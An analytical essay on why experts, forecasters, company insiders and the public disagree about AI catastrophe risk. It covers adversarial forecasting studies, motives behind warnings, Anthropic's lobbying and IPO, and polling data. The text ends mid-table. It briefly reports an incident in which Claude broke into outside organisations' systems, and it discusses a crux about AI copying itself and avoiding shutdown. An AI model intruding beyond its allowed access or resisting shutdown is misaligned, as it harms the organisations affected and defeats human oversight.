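The AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart after months of discussion. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Discussion should have brought the groups together if the experts had worried only because they were poor forecasters, or if the superforecasters had been calm only because they knew little about AI. But many participants also had other questions to answer and may never have examined the case about AI closely.

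The Forecasting Research Institute therefore organised a second project, about AI alone. The Institute's full report says the project ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 experts on AI who were concerned about it and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant about 31.

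According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (March 2024), the concerned group ended with a median probability of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved far towards the other, although each could summarise the other's arguments well.

This is the best evidence against the charge that either side is ignorant. Most of the sceptics weren't AI researchers, but they had spent two working weeks on the subject and could state the case for concern. The concerned participants knew AI and had heard the objections from people with excellent forecasting records. At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

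The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

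Such an event is difficult to define. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong commented that one possible criterion, an AI that can break into secure computing clusters and run across them, seemed much harder to meet than the others, and estimated that a human team would need several engineers to do it. If the two groups had different abilities in mind, they could agree on a crux and still disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened.

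The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics' median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the project's most thought-provoking results. It suggests that many of the sceptics understood how AI could end badly but expected change to come slowly. The comparison isn't exact, because the 1,000-year question also covered outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe.

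*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) likewise reports that neither side changed its long-term estimates and that the differences shrank over longer periods. Both results come from a small group of people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. The concerned participants came through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. People with such firm views are probably harder to persuade than the average researcher, so the project can't show how much 80 hours of reading would change the views of someone who had never considered the question.

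### Whether the better forecasters worry more

The two sides' forecasting records so far don't show which of them to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts on questions that had been resolved by 2025, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Participants who had forecast well were not clearly more or less worried about the long-term risks than those who had forecast badly.

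Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' calm, since the sceptics' view in the later project seemed to depend on change being slow. But someone can expect AI to improve quickly and still think people will keep it under control, as Hassabis does.

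The check is also less decisive than it sounds. Only a few of the questions were about AI, and when most participants are about equally accurate, a link between accuracy and worry is hard to detect. Skill at forecasting three years ahead may not carry over to 2100, because nobody can learn from their mistakes on forecasts that take that long to check.

### What more information would and would not change

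Lack of information probably explains some scepticism and some alarm. An hour with Gates might change the mind of a researcher who thinks the worry is about conscious robots. Someone who thinks today's chatbots secretly want to kill him might calm down after a class on how they work. The surveys suggest that such people, who have no considered view, are common, since many experts know little about even the basic ideas of AI safety.

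Ignorance is a poor explanation for disagreement among people who know the arguments. Field uses a better one from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach to AI risk from a philosophical one. Engineers start with the problems of existing systems and ask which will get worse. Philosophers start with very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems. An engineer and a philosopher could read the same papers and reach very different estimates of the risk because they disagree about how much a thought experiment can show.

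More facts about present systems would help settle the disagreement only if both sides agreed on what those facts implied for later systems. The collaboration searched for cruxes to try to get that agreement in advance, but after eight weeks its 22 participants had found little that would bring their views closer together by 2030.

A fairer test of how information affects concern would use people who haven't made up their minds. It could follow the comparison of accepted and rejected applicants to an AI safety programme, but admit people by lottery. Teaching half of those admitted about machine learning and the other half about AI safety would test both charges of ignorance.

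## Whether concern follows money and employment

If differences in knowledge don't explain who worries about AI, money might. The claim that warnings serve the people who give them can be tested against the timing of the warnings, the views of people without a stake, and how companies lobby.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the stories about hidden commercial motives "clearly false". He argues that independent experts worry as much as company staff, that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The first two arguments are factual and can be checked.

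### What company heads said before they had companies

In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and that governments should regulate it. Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. After an early AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, he agreed to give $10 million to the cause.

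The record for Dario Amodei begins in October 2013, when he worked outside the technology industry and debated AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others. Joining a debate is weaker evidence of belief than a direct statement. But in July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate.

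Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, so Astral Codex Ten isn't quite right that he had no business ventures in AI at the time. He said he invested to keep an eye on the technology. Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in many kinds of start-ups. It is hard to see how predicting the end of humanity would have helped either man's investments, since there was no law to shape and no product to sell.

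These statements therefore count heavily against the idea that the companies' interests created the belief, since the warnings began before the companies existed.

These statements are much weaker evidence of what the speakers did with the belief afterwards. Someone who sincerely feared a danger before having a financial stake in it can still exaggerate it after acquiring one. In his 2015 text, Altman wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because the first superhuman machine would matter so much. Three months later he suggested to Musk that somebody other than Google should build it first, according to emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He may have been entirely sincere in both messages, but the argument in the second gave him a reason to do what an ambitious investor might have wanted to do anyway.

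In 2017, people inside OpenAI apparently didn't think of fear as good for business. Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Amodei had hired as an adviser on policy and ethics, proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. He told the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If warnings of catastrophe were an obvious way to raise money, Brockman should have liked the plan. This account relies on the memory of one participant, who lost the argument, but it fits the dates.

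### People with little or nothing to gain

Alexander says independent experts are "just as concerned", citing the latest AI Impacts survey, in which about half of the respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance. But the survey reached too few people at the frontier companies to support that comparison.

Most of the survey's respondents probably have no stake in a frontier company, and many of them still see a substantial risk. This shows that money doesn't explain why most concerned researchers are worried, even if insiders turn out to be more worried.

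Alexander also names Hinton and Bengio as experts unaffiliated with a major AI company, a few lines after reporting that Hinton quit Google in 2023. Hinton had worked there for ten years, so Bengio, who remained a university professor, is the better example. Hinton spoke out most strongly after leaving Google, and he said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, so his employment seems to have kept his warnings quieter.

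Other people have left frontier companies and kept warning about AI. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares employees had already earned. But Kokotajlo didn't know that when he refused, so his choice is still good evidence that he meant what he said.

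Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the most disputed case. Alexander writes that Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports Coxon's own account that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Neither he nor Anthropic has published a value for the shares, so "millions" is a guess. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) relays a claim, based partly on a conference photograph from July, that he had been there less than two months. If so, he was further from owning any shares.

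Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. This financial interest weakens his critics' case, since his post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Soon afterwards Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly citing growing worries about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credits Coxon with postponing the sale, but says OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway. If Coxon did cause the delay, he postponed a sale that could have made him richer.

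#### The publicity behind one resignation

Critics reply that Coxon's warning was a campaign. The news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a communications firm that represents Yudkowsky, was helping to arrange Coxon's media appearances. It cited an email from 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, and two people familiar with the matter. On the same day, Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) says this denial was false. Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it. He also said he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

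The email is dated a day later, so it is consistent with what he told the Post, but it is hard to reconcile with what he told Fox. According to amuseonx in *Follow the Power*, the Wall Street Journal also published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's post, so somebody had briefed the newspaper in advance. On balance, the evidence that Coxon had organised help is fairly good, although Pirate Wires' two witnesses are anonymous.

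None of it bears much on whether he believed the warning. Someone who gives up a job to warn people wants them to hear about it. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Pirate Wires didn't claim he had invented the danger. DEY.'s clients have also included Timnit Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms, so hiring the firm doesn't reveal a client's opinions about AI.

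The newsletter amuseonx puts more weight on grants from Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn's fund to groups whose leaders first shared Coxon's post. They include $516,000 recommended in 2025 for Encode AI, where Nathan Calvin is general counsel. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. Calvin's later conduct is a better test, because if the money had bought support for Anthropic, he should have defended the company. He has instead published a list of nine complaints against it.

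Coxon probably took an interest in long-term risks before he had a salary or shares to protect, which suggests self-selection. Townhall reports, as a reason for suspicion, that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from a programme for people interested in the long-term future. The scholarship came before most or all of his three years at AI companies. His earlier interest also makes his resignation weaker evidence that the work itself alarmed him. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "not yet" cutting corners, and he disclosed no hidden incident. His sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it adds little information about the danger.

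#### What colleagues say, and who stays silent

Coxon wrote that many executives sound sensible in the press and express fear in private. If the fear were advertising, we would expect them to express it in public instead. Two senior researchers who still work at Anthropic backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

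Marks's remark fits every theory, so it is weaker evidence against the companies' critics than it sounds. Senior staff usually hold more shares, they see more of what the models can do, and many of them joined when Anthropic was a small group of people who had left OpenAI because they were worried. Marks himself said developers carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

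The people who resign in public are also a biased sample. An employee who leaves because he thinks the alarm is silly has little reason to announce it, and few newspapers would print the story. Others may be contractually barred from speaking. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays an allegation that Anthropic put secret clauses against criticism into its severance agreements and dropped them only after the public outcry over OpenAI's. Also, not every resignation over safety expresses a fear of extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026, and thezvi describes Robinson's worries as mundane in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

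### Why company staff and academics disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, seven of whom worked at a frontier company at the time. Twenty of the 25 ranked automated AI research as one of the worst risks, including at least 13 of the 18 who did not work at a frontier company. Excluding the four former employees as well, at least nine of the remaining 14 agreed. In this sample, worry about automated research clearly extends beyond the companies' employees.

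Most of the invited researchers did not take part, and those who find the subject ridiculous were probably more likely to decline. But the interviewers did ask participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

Company staff and academics differed most over whether AI would improve explosively. Current company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Participants offered three explanations for this difference.

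Some sceptics pointed to self-interest, since frontier companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. But academics described incentives in academia too. One doctoral student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that anyone who isn't criticising comes across as not knowing enough. Self-interest might therefore also lead university researchers to keep quiet about such beliefs.

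A former company researcher attributed insiders' views to what they had seen, saying they had watched the systems improve for years and that earlier objections had "just turned out to be false". The researcher no longer worked for a frontier company, which makes self-interest a less likely explanation, though a former employee may still own shares. Insiders also plausibly know more, because the companies test models before anyone else sees them. But they hear the optimistic case every day from colleagues, and their leaders encourage these discussions.

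Other participants thought that "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. That would produce the whole gap without anyone changing their mind.

If a salary produces the belief, the belief should fade in people who give up the salary. The four former employees had mixed views on how clear the path was, which slightly favours self-interest as the explanation. But sceptics may also have been more likely to leave, and four people are too few to settle the question.

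Participants who knew China's research community reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and a Chinese professor said that companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". If he is right, those companies have a strong profit motive but don't believe in an intelligence explosion, so the motive alone is not enough to produce the belief. This evidence is second-hand, though, and Chinese companies may simply have different customers and investors to impress.

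Anthropic is one of the companies whose interests are at issue, and Field and colleagues used its model, Claude, to sort participants' positions into the categories they compare. David Krueger, one of the three researchers, later signed a public attack on Anthropic. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong, but with only 25 interviews, a person could easily have checked the categories.

### What the companies lobbied for

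Companies' lobbying can reveal more than their essays because it affects their costs. In an early example, OpenAI resisted European rules for a model it was selling while warning about future systems. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The final law did not treat such models as high-risk by default. In May 2023, less than a week before the statement on extinction appeared with his signature, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

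California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a harder test because it dealt directly with catastrophe. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, and it would have let the state sue them over disasters. It would not have applied to most smaller companies.

| Group | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta | Opposed it |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits likely outweighed the costs |
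| Musk, who owned xAI | Supported it |
| More than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies | Urged the governor to sign it |
| Governor Gavin Newsom | Vetoed it |

OpenAI's opposition is consistent with the theory of regulatory capture, since a company that wanted to shut out rivals would also dislike liability and exemptions for small firms, but ordinary reluctance to bear costs explains it just as well. Anthropic fits the theory worse. It asked California to give up most of its powers to punish a company before any harm occurred, and to rely more on holding companies liable after a catastrophe. A company trying to capture its regulator should prefer inspections it can afford and no liability. The employees fit the theory worst, since many of them probably owned shares in companies that the bill would have burdened.

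Anthropic's record in 2026 is more open to criticism. A draft federal bill it had shared with Congress leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that the draft was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and that it would have overridden so much state law that passing nothing might have been as good. Calvin objected that it seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

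Sacks complained that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted a computing threshold low enough to catch small companies, which sounds like the opposite of Calvin's complaint. Both could be true, since a law that covered small companies but was almost impossible to use against a large one would be close to what regulatory capture would produce. But nobody has shown that the two men are describing the same text.

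Amodei answered Calvin by listing things that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including support for California's SB 53, strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. That is easy for some, such as the delay to Mythos, which attracted a great deal of publicity, but difficult for the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on military use and ended up in a legal battle with the government.

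One item on Calvin's own list counts against the advertising theory. When Claude broke into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic could have used the incident to show how dangerous its product was. Instead, it wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a letter it later walked back. A company that profited from fear of uncontrollable AI would have played the incident up, whereas Anthropic did roughly what a company would do if it needed customers and legislators to trust it.

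The heads of the companies have also been selective about what they sign. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six signatories among current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none among their leaders. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which made no specific demands. They may think a ban would be a mistake, but they also stood to lose more from it than almost anyone. Among the eight companies the institute checked, the only chief executive to sign was Peng Zhang of z.AI, a Chinese company that was behind the leading American companies and would have lost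 less.

### A dropped promise and a share sale

The clearest case of belief conflicting with self-interest is Anthropic's promise to pause. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic might therefore have had to stop even if its competitors continued. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026.

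The usual defence is that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. That may be correct, but people could have said the same in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026, keeping it might have cost far more. People often notice flaws in a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, without being dishonest.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is harsher, saying in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. But if the promise was mainly marketing, it was strange for Anthropic to drop it nine months before it needed to impress the largest group of investors in history.

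That share sale, on 19 November 2026, raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares sold at $83 and closed at just over $97. Months of warnings hadn't frightened investors away. It is impossible to tell from the price whether the warnings attracted them, because Anthropic's revenue had been growing extraordinarily fast. OpenAI gave similar warnings in the same months and cited safety as a reason not to sell shares.

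Anthropic's IPO filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presents this as a possible competitive advantage, according to Mint. This is the beginning of the process that Anthropic warns could escape human control. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company warns the public about self-improving AI and boasts about it to investors.

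The two messages are consistent, since a process can be both profitable and dangerous. But the filing gives Anthropic's new shareholders a reason to want the cycle to continue. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the sale, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure". He announced the six-week delay to the next model 11 days later, which is some evidence that he meant it, although Anthropic already had the investors' money by then.

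#### Critics who share the fear

The day before the sale, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the centre says it joined "a rare coalition".

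The coalition is odd. Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, signed the statement along with Yampolskiy, Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety. All four think AI could end humanity. Gary Marcus and Émile Torres, who criticise such predictions, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. The signatories agree about Anthropic's conduct and little else, so the statement is poor evidence of what any of them thinks about extinction.

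It is much better evidence about who benefits from the fear. If the alarm served Anthropic, the most alarmed people outside the company should have helped it just before the sale, but they told investors to stay away. Like the sceptics, they also accused Anthropic of using safety as a brand. Sacks sees the branding as a reason to doubt the danger, whereas Soares thinks the danger is real and the branding hides how little Anthropic is doing about it.

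Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin runs a rival AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Dossier claims that Anthropic and its alarmed critics are rival factions that both want to take control of AI away from ordinary people. A wish for influence can bias even people who earn nothing from it. But everyone who campaigns for a policy wants influence, including those who, like Dossier, campaign for unrestricted open models, so this motive can't explain why only one side is afraid.

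### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

The distraction charge resurfaced in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman were warning the United Nations. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were "once again" talking about existential risk while neglecting dangers that already exist, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the focus on existential risk suits companies that would rather not discuss surveillance or the environmental effects of data centres. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training.

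The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's potential for catastrophe, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, and then said how much various risks from AI worried them. If fear of extinction distracts people from other worries, those who read about catastrophe should have become less concerned about present harms such as bias and false information.

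Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms. They still worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments were large, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

So individual readers can worry about two things at once. The experiments don't show that the same is true of a parliament or a newspaper, which has limited time and space. A committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on military drones, even if every member cares about both. Testing Shoker's version would require counting hearings, bills and articles before and after a wave of warnings to see whether attention to present harms fell.

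The coalition against Anthropic at least shows that the two causes can help each other. The head of the Authors Guild, which represents writers in copyright disputes, and a campaigner for children's online safety both signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They evidently thought that joining people who fear extinction would bring their own causes more attention, or at least not take any away.

### Lying, bias or amplification

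The claim that people invent the danger for profit is the weakest of the three versions of the charge. It can't explain why Altman and Musk gave their warnings so early, why academics with no shares agree with them, or why Kokotajlo risked $2 million. Individual executives may still say things they don't believe. Alexander is right to reject this version, but he also concludes from its failure that the other two are wrong, and his evidence doesn't show that.

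Bias is still a plausible explanation, mainly for what the executives recommend. They believed AI was dangerous before their companies existed. They have given up much less for the belief that their own company must therefore stay ahead, and have earned a great deal from it. Calvin's list includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If that is true, nearly anything that keeps Anthropic ahead counts as a safety measure, including dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic's leaders may have reached that conclusion honestly, but they would have had strong reasons to want it even if it were false.

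The claim that others amplified Coxon's warning also holds up. He probably had professional help, and advocates spread his post within minutes. The Associated Press also reports that the companies saw his resignation as an opportunity to advertise their own caution. This helps explain why so many people heard one researcher's opinion in September 2026, but not why he held it or why many researchers had held similar opinions for years.

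The executives' self-interest is a stronger reason to discount their advice than to discount their fears. Many people with nothing to gain also think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so that view doesn't depend on trusting Amodei. Far fewer of them think the solution is for Anthropic to build it first.

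## Who in the general public expects AI catastrophe

Most people don't work for an AI company or belong to an AI safety group, so a salary or a close-knit community can't be the main reason for their views on AI. Polls give a rough idea of whether worried people know less about AI than others or share a recognisable profile, but the number of worried people depends heavily on the question asked.

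### How many people are worried

In mid-September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of this, and 26 per cent saw a moderate risk. Politico combined the three groups and wrote that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But the largest of the three groups saw only a moderate risk, an answer that an AI researcher who gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance might also choose.

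In October 2025, 53 per cent of the 1,770 adults in a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity one day. Android Central (2025) reports that 61 per cent in the same poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". The two shares add to 114 per cent, so at least 14 per cent of the sample called both outcomes likely. Those answers could be consistent if, for example, respondents expected governments to destroy humanity with AI weapons no cleverer than people. But many of them probably judged each statement separately and agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

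More people say they are concerned about AI catastrophe than say they expect it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. The share is about half the Yahoo/YouGov figure, although both questions asked about likelihood. Possible reasons are that extinction sounds more final than the destruction of humanity and that registered voters differ from adults in general.

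People mention AI less often when they have to compare it with other dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, followed by climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). Robots or AI came fifth with 16 per cent, ahead of a religious apocalypse (12) and the bees dying out (11).

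Even seeing AI on a list reminds people that it is a possible answer. A fully open question would probably produce an even lower number, as it did among researchers, where only 3 per cent named existential risk unprompted as their main concern about AI. When The Argument asked voters for their two most important political issues, only 6 per cent listed AI.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
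| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher, including 17% almost certain |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
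| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction, from a list | 16% chose robots or AI |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Two most important issues | 6% listed AI |

The polls were taken in different months, so some of the variation may reflect real changes of opinion. Concern that AI will end the human race rose between March and June 2025, according to YouGov (2025), and Politico asked its questions while Coxon's warning was in the news. But only very large swings in opinion could explain the whole range.

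It is also unclear what kind of catastrophe people have in mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Few of these fears seem to involve an intelligence explosion. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), few Americans thought that AI at the level of human experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

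### Politics, sex and age

Trump and Harris voters differ more in Politico's poll than Blaze Media's emphasis on their agreement suggests. The same share of each group, 17 per cent, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 72 per cent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61 per cent of Trump voters. Harris voters were also more likely to want a pause in AI development (58 per cent to 44 per cent).

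A YouGov (2026) poll of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March found a similar gap between the parties on a broader question. Overall, 41 per cent were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, including 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans.

YouGov's list of extinction risks seems to show the opposite, since 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats chose AI. The difference is small enough to be chance. The format could also explain it, because people could choose only three risks, and 56 per cent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. A Democrat could worry about AI as much as a Republican and still leave it out.

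Men are much more likely than women to feel positive about AI, but about as likely to see it as a potential cause of extinction. In the YouGov survey, 34 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women felt positive about AI, while 16 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women chose it as a likely cause of extinction. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) cites an earlier study in which men and women differed on a measure of "AI Hope" but not on one of "AI Doom".

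Income also seems to affect the two attitudes differently. Fox News reports that 54 per cent of voters in households earning at least $100,000 view AI favourably, making them one of the groups most favourable to it. But in YouGov's survey, 21 per cent of people in that income bracket named AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 15 per cent of those earning under $50,000. That gap could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that poorer people are more afraid of extinction.

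The evidence on age conflicts. In YouGov's survey, 21 per cent of adults under 30 chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11 per cent of those over 65. Two surveys from the summer of 2026 asked about AI more generally and put the oldest group at opposite ends:

| Age | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Expect AI to be bad for the US over ten years |
|---|---|---|
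| 18–29 | 55% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 51% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 47% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 30% |

The first column of figures comes from the Pew Research Center (2026) and the second from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Older people may dislike encountering AI in daily life without expecting it to damage the country. Many younger people have a career ahead of them and may be thinking about jobs when they predict AI's effects over ten years.

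Age patterns also change quickly. In 2024 Pew found that 59 per cent of people over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39 per cent of those under 30. Two years later, the 20-point gap had shrunk to four points, entirely because younger people had become more concerned.

There is very little evidence on how religion relates to belief in AI catastrophe. Fox News reports that 52 per cent of Catholic voters view AI favourably, but that doesn't measure whether they expect catastrophe. In YouGov's survey, people in the American Northeast were the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction (25 per cent) and the least likely to name a religious apocalypse (3 per cent). In the South, the figures were 16 and 17 per cent. If anything, this pattern fits the idea that AI fills a gap left by religion, but it doesn't show that individuals swapped one belief for the other, and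 only 200 of the respondents lived in the Northeast.

### What the Swedish survey adds

Comparing groups on one characteristic at a time can mislead, because younger people also differ from older ones in education and in their use of AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how each characteristic is related to the outcome while holding the others constant. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults in 2024, and 1,026 (25 per cent) completed the survey.

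About a third of these people (33.9 per cent) thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Fewer (28.4 per cent) thought it would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. So at least one in twenty expected the first outcome but not the second. Some of them may have imagined a highly intelligent computer that can't do physical jobs such as plumbing. AI researchers are also more doubtful when a question mentions occupations instead of tasks, so the wording may have lowered the second figure.

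Only 9.5 per cent of the Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years, and nearly a third of those who expected it at all thought it was more than 20 years away.

The researchers then sorted people by their pattern of answers to five questions, leaving out the one about machines doing every job. This produced three groups:

| Group | Share of respondents | Expect uncontrollable superintelligence | Expect mass unemployment | Expect serious harm to democracy |
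|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 47% | 11% | 21% | 14% |
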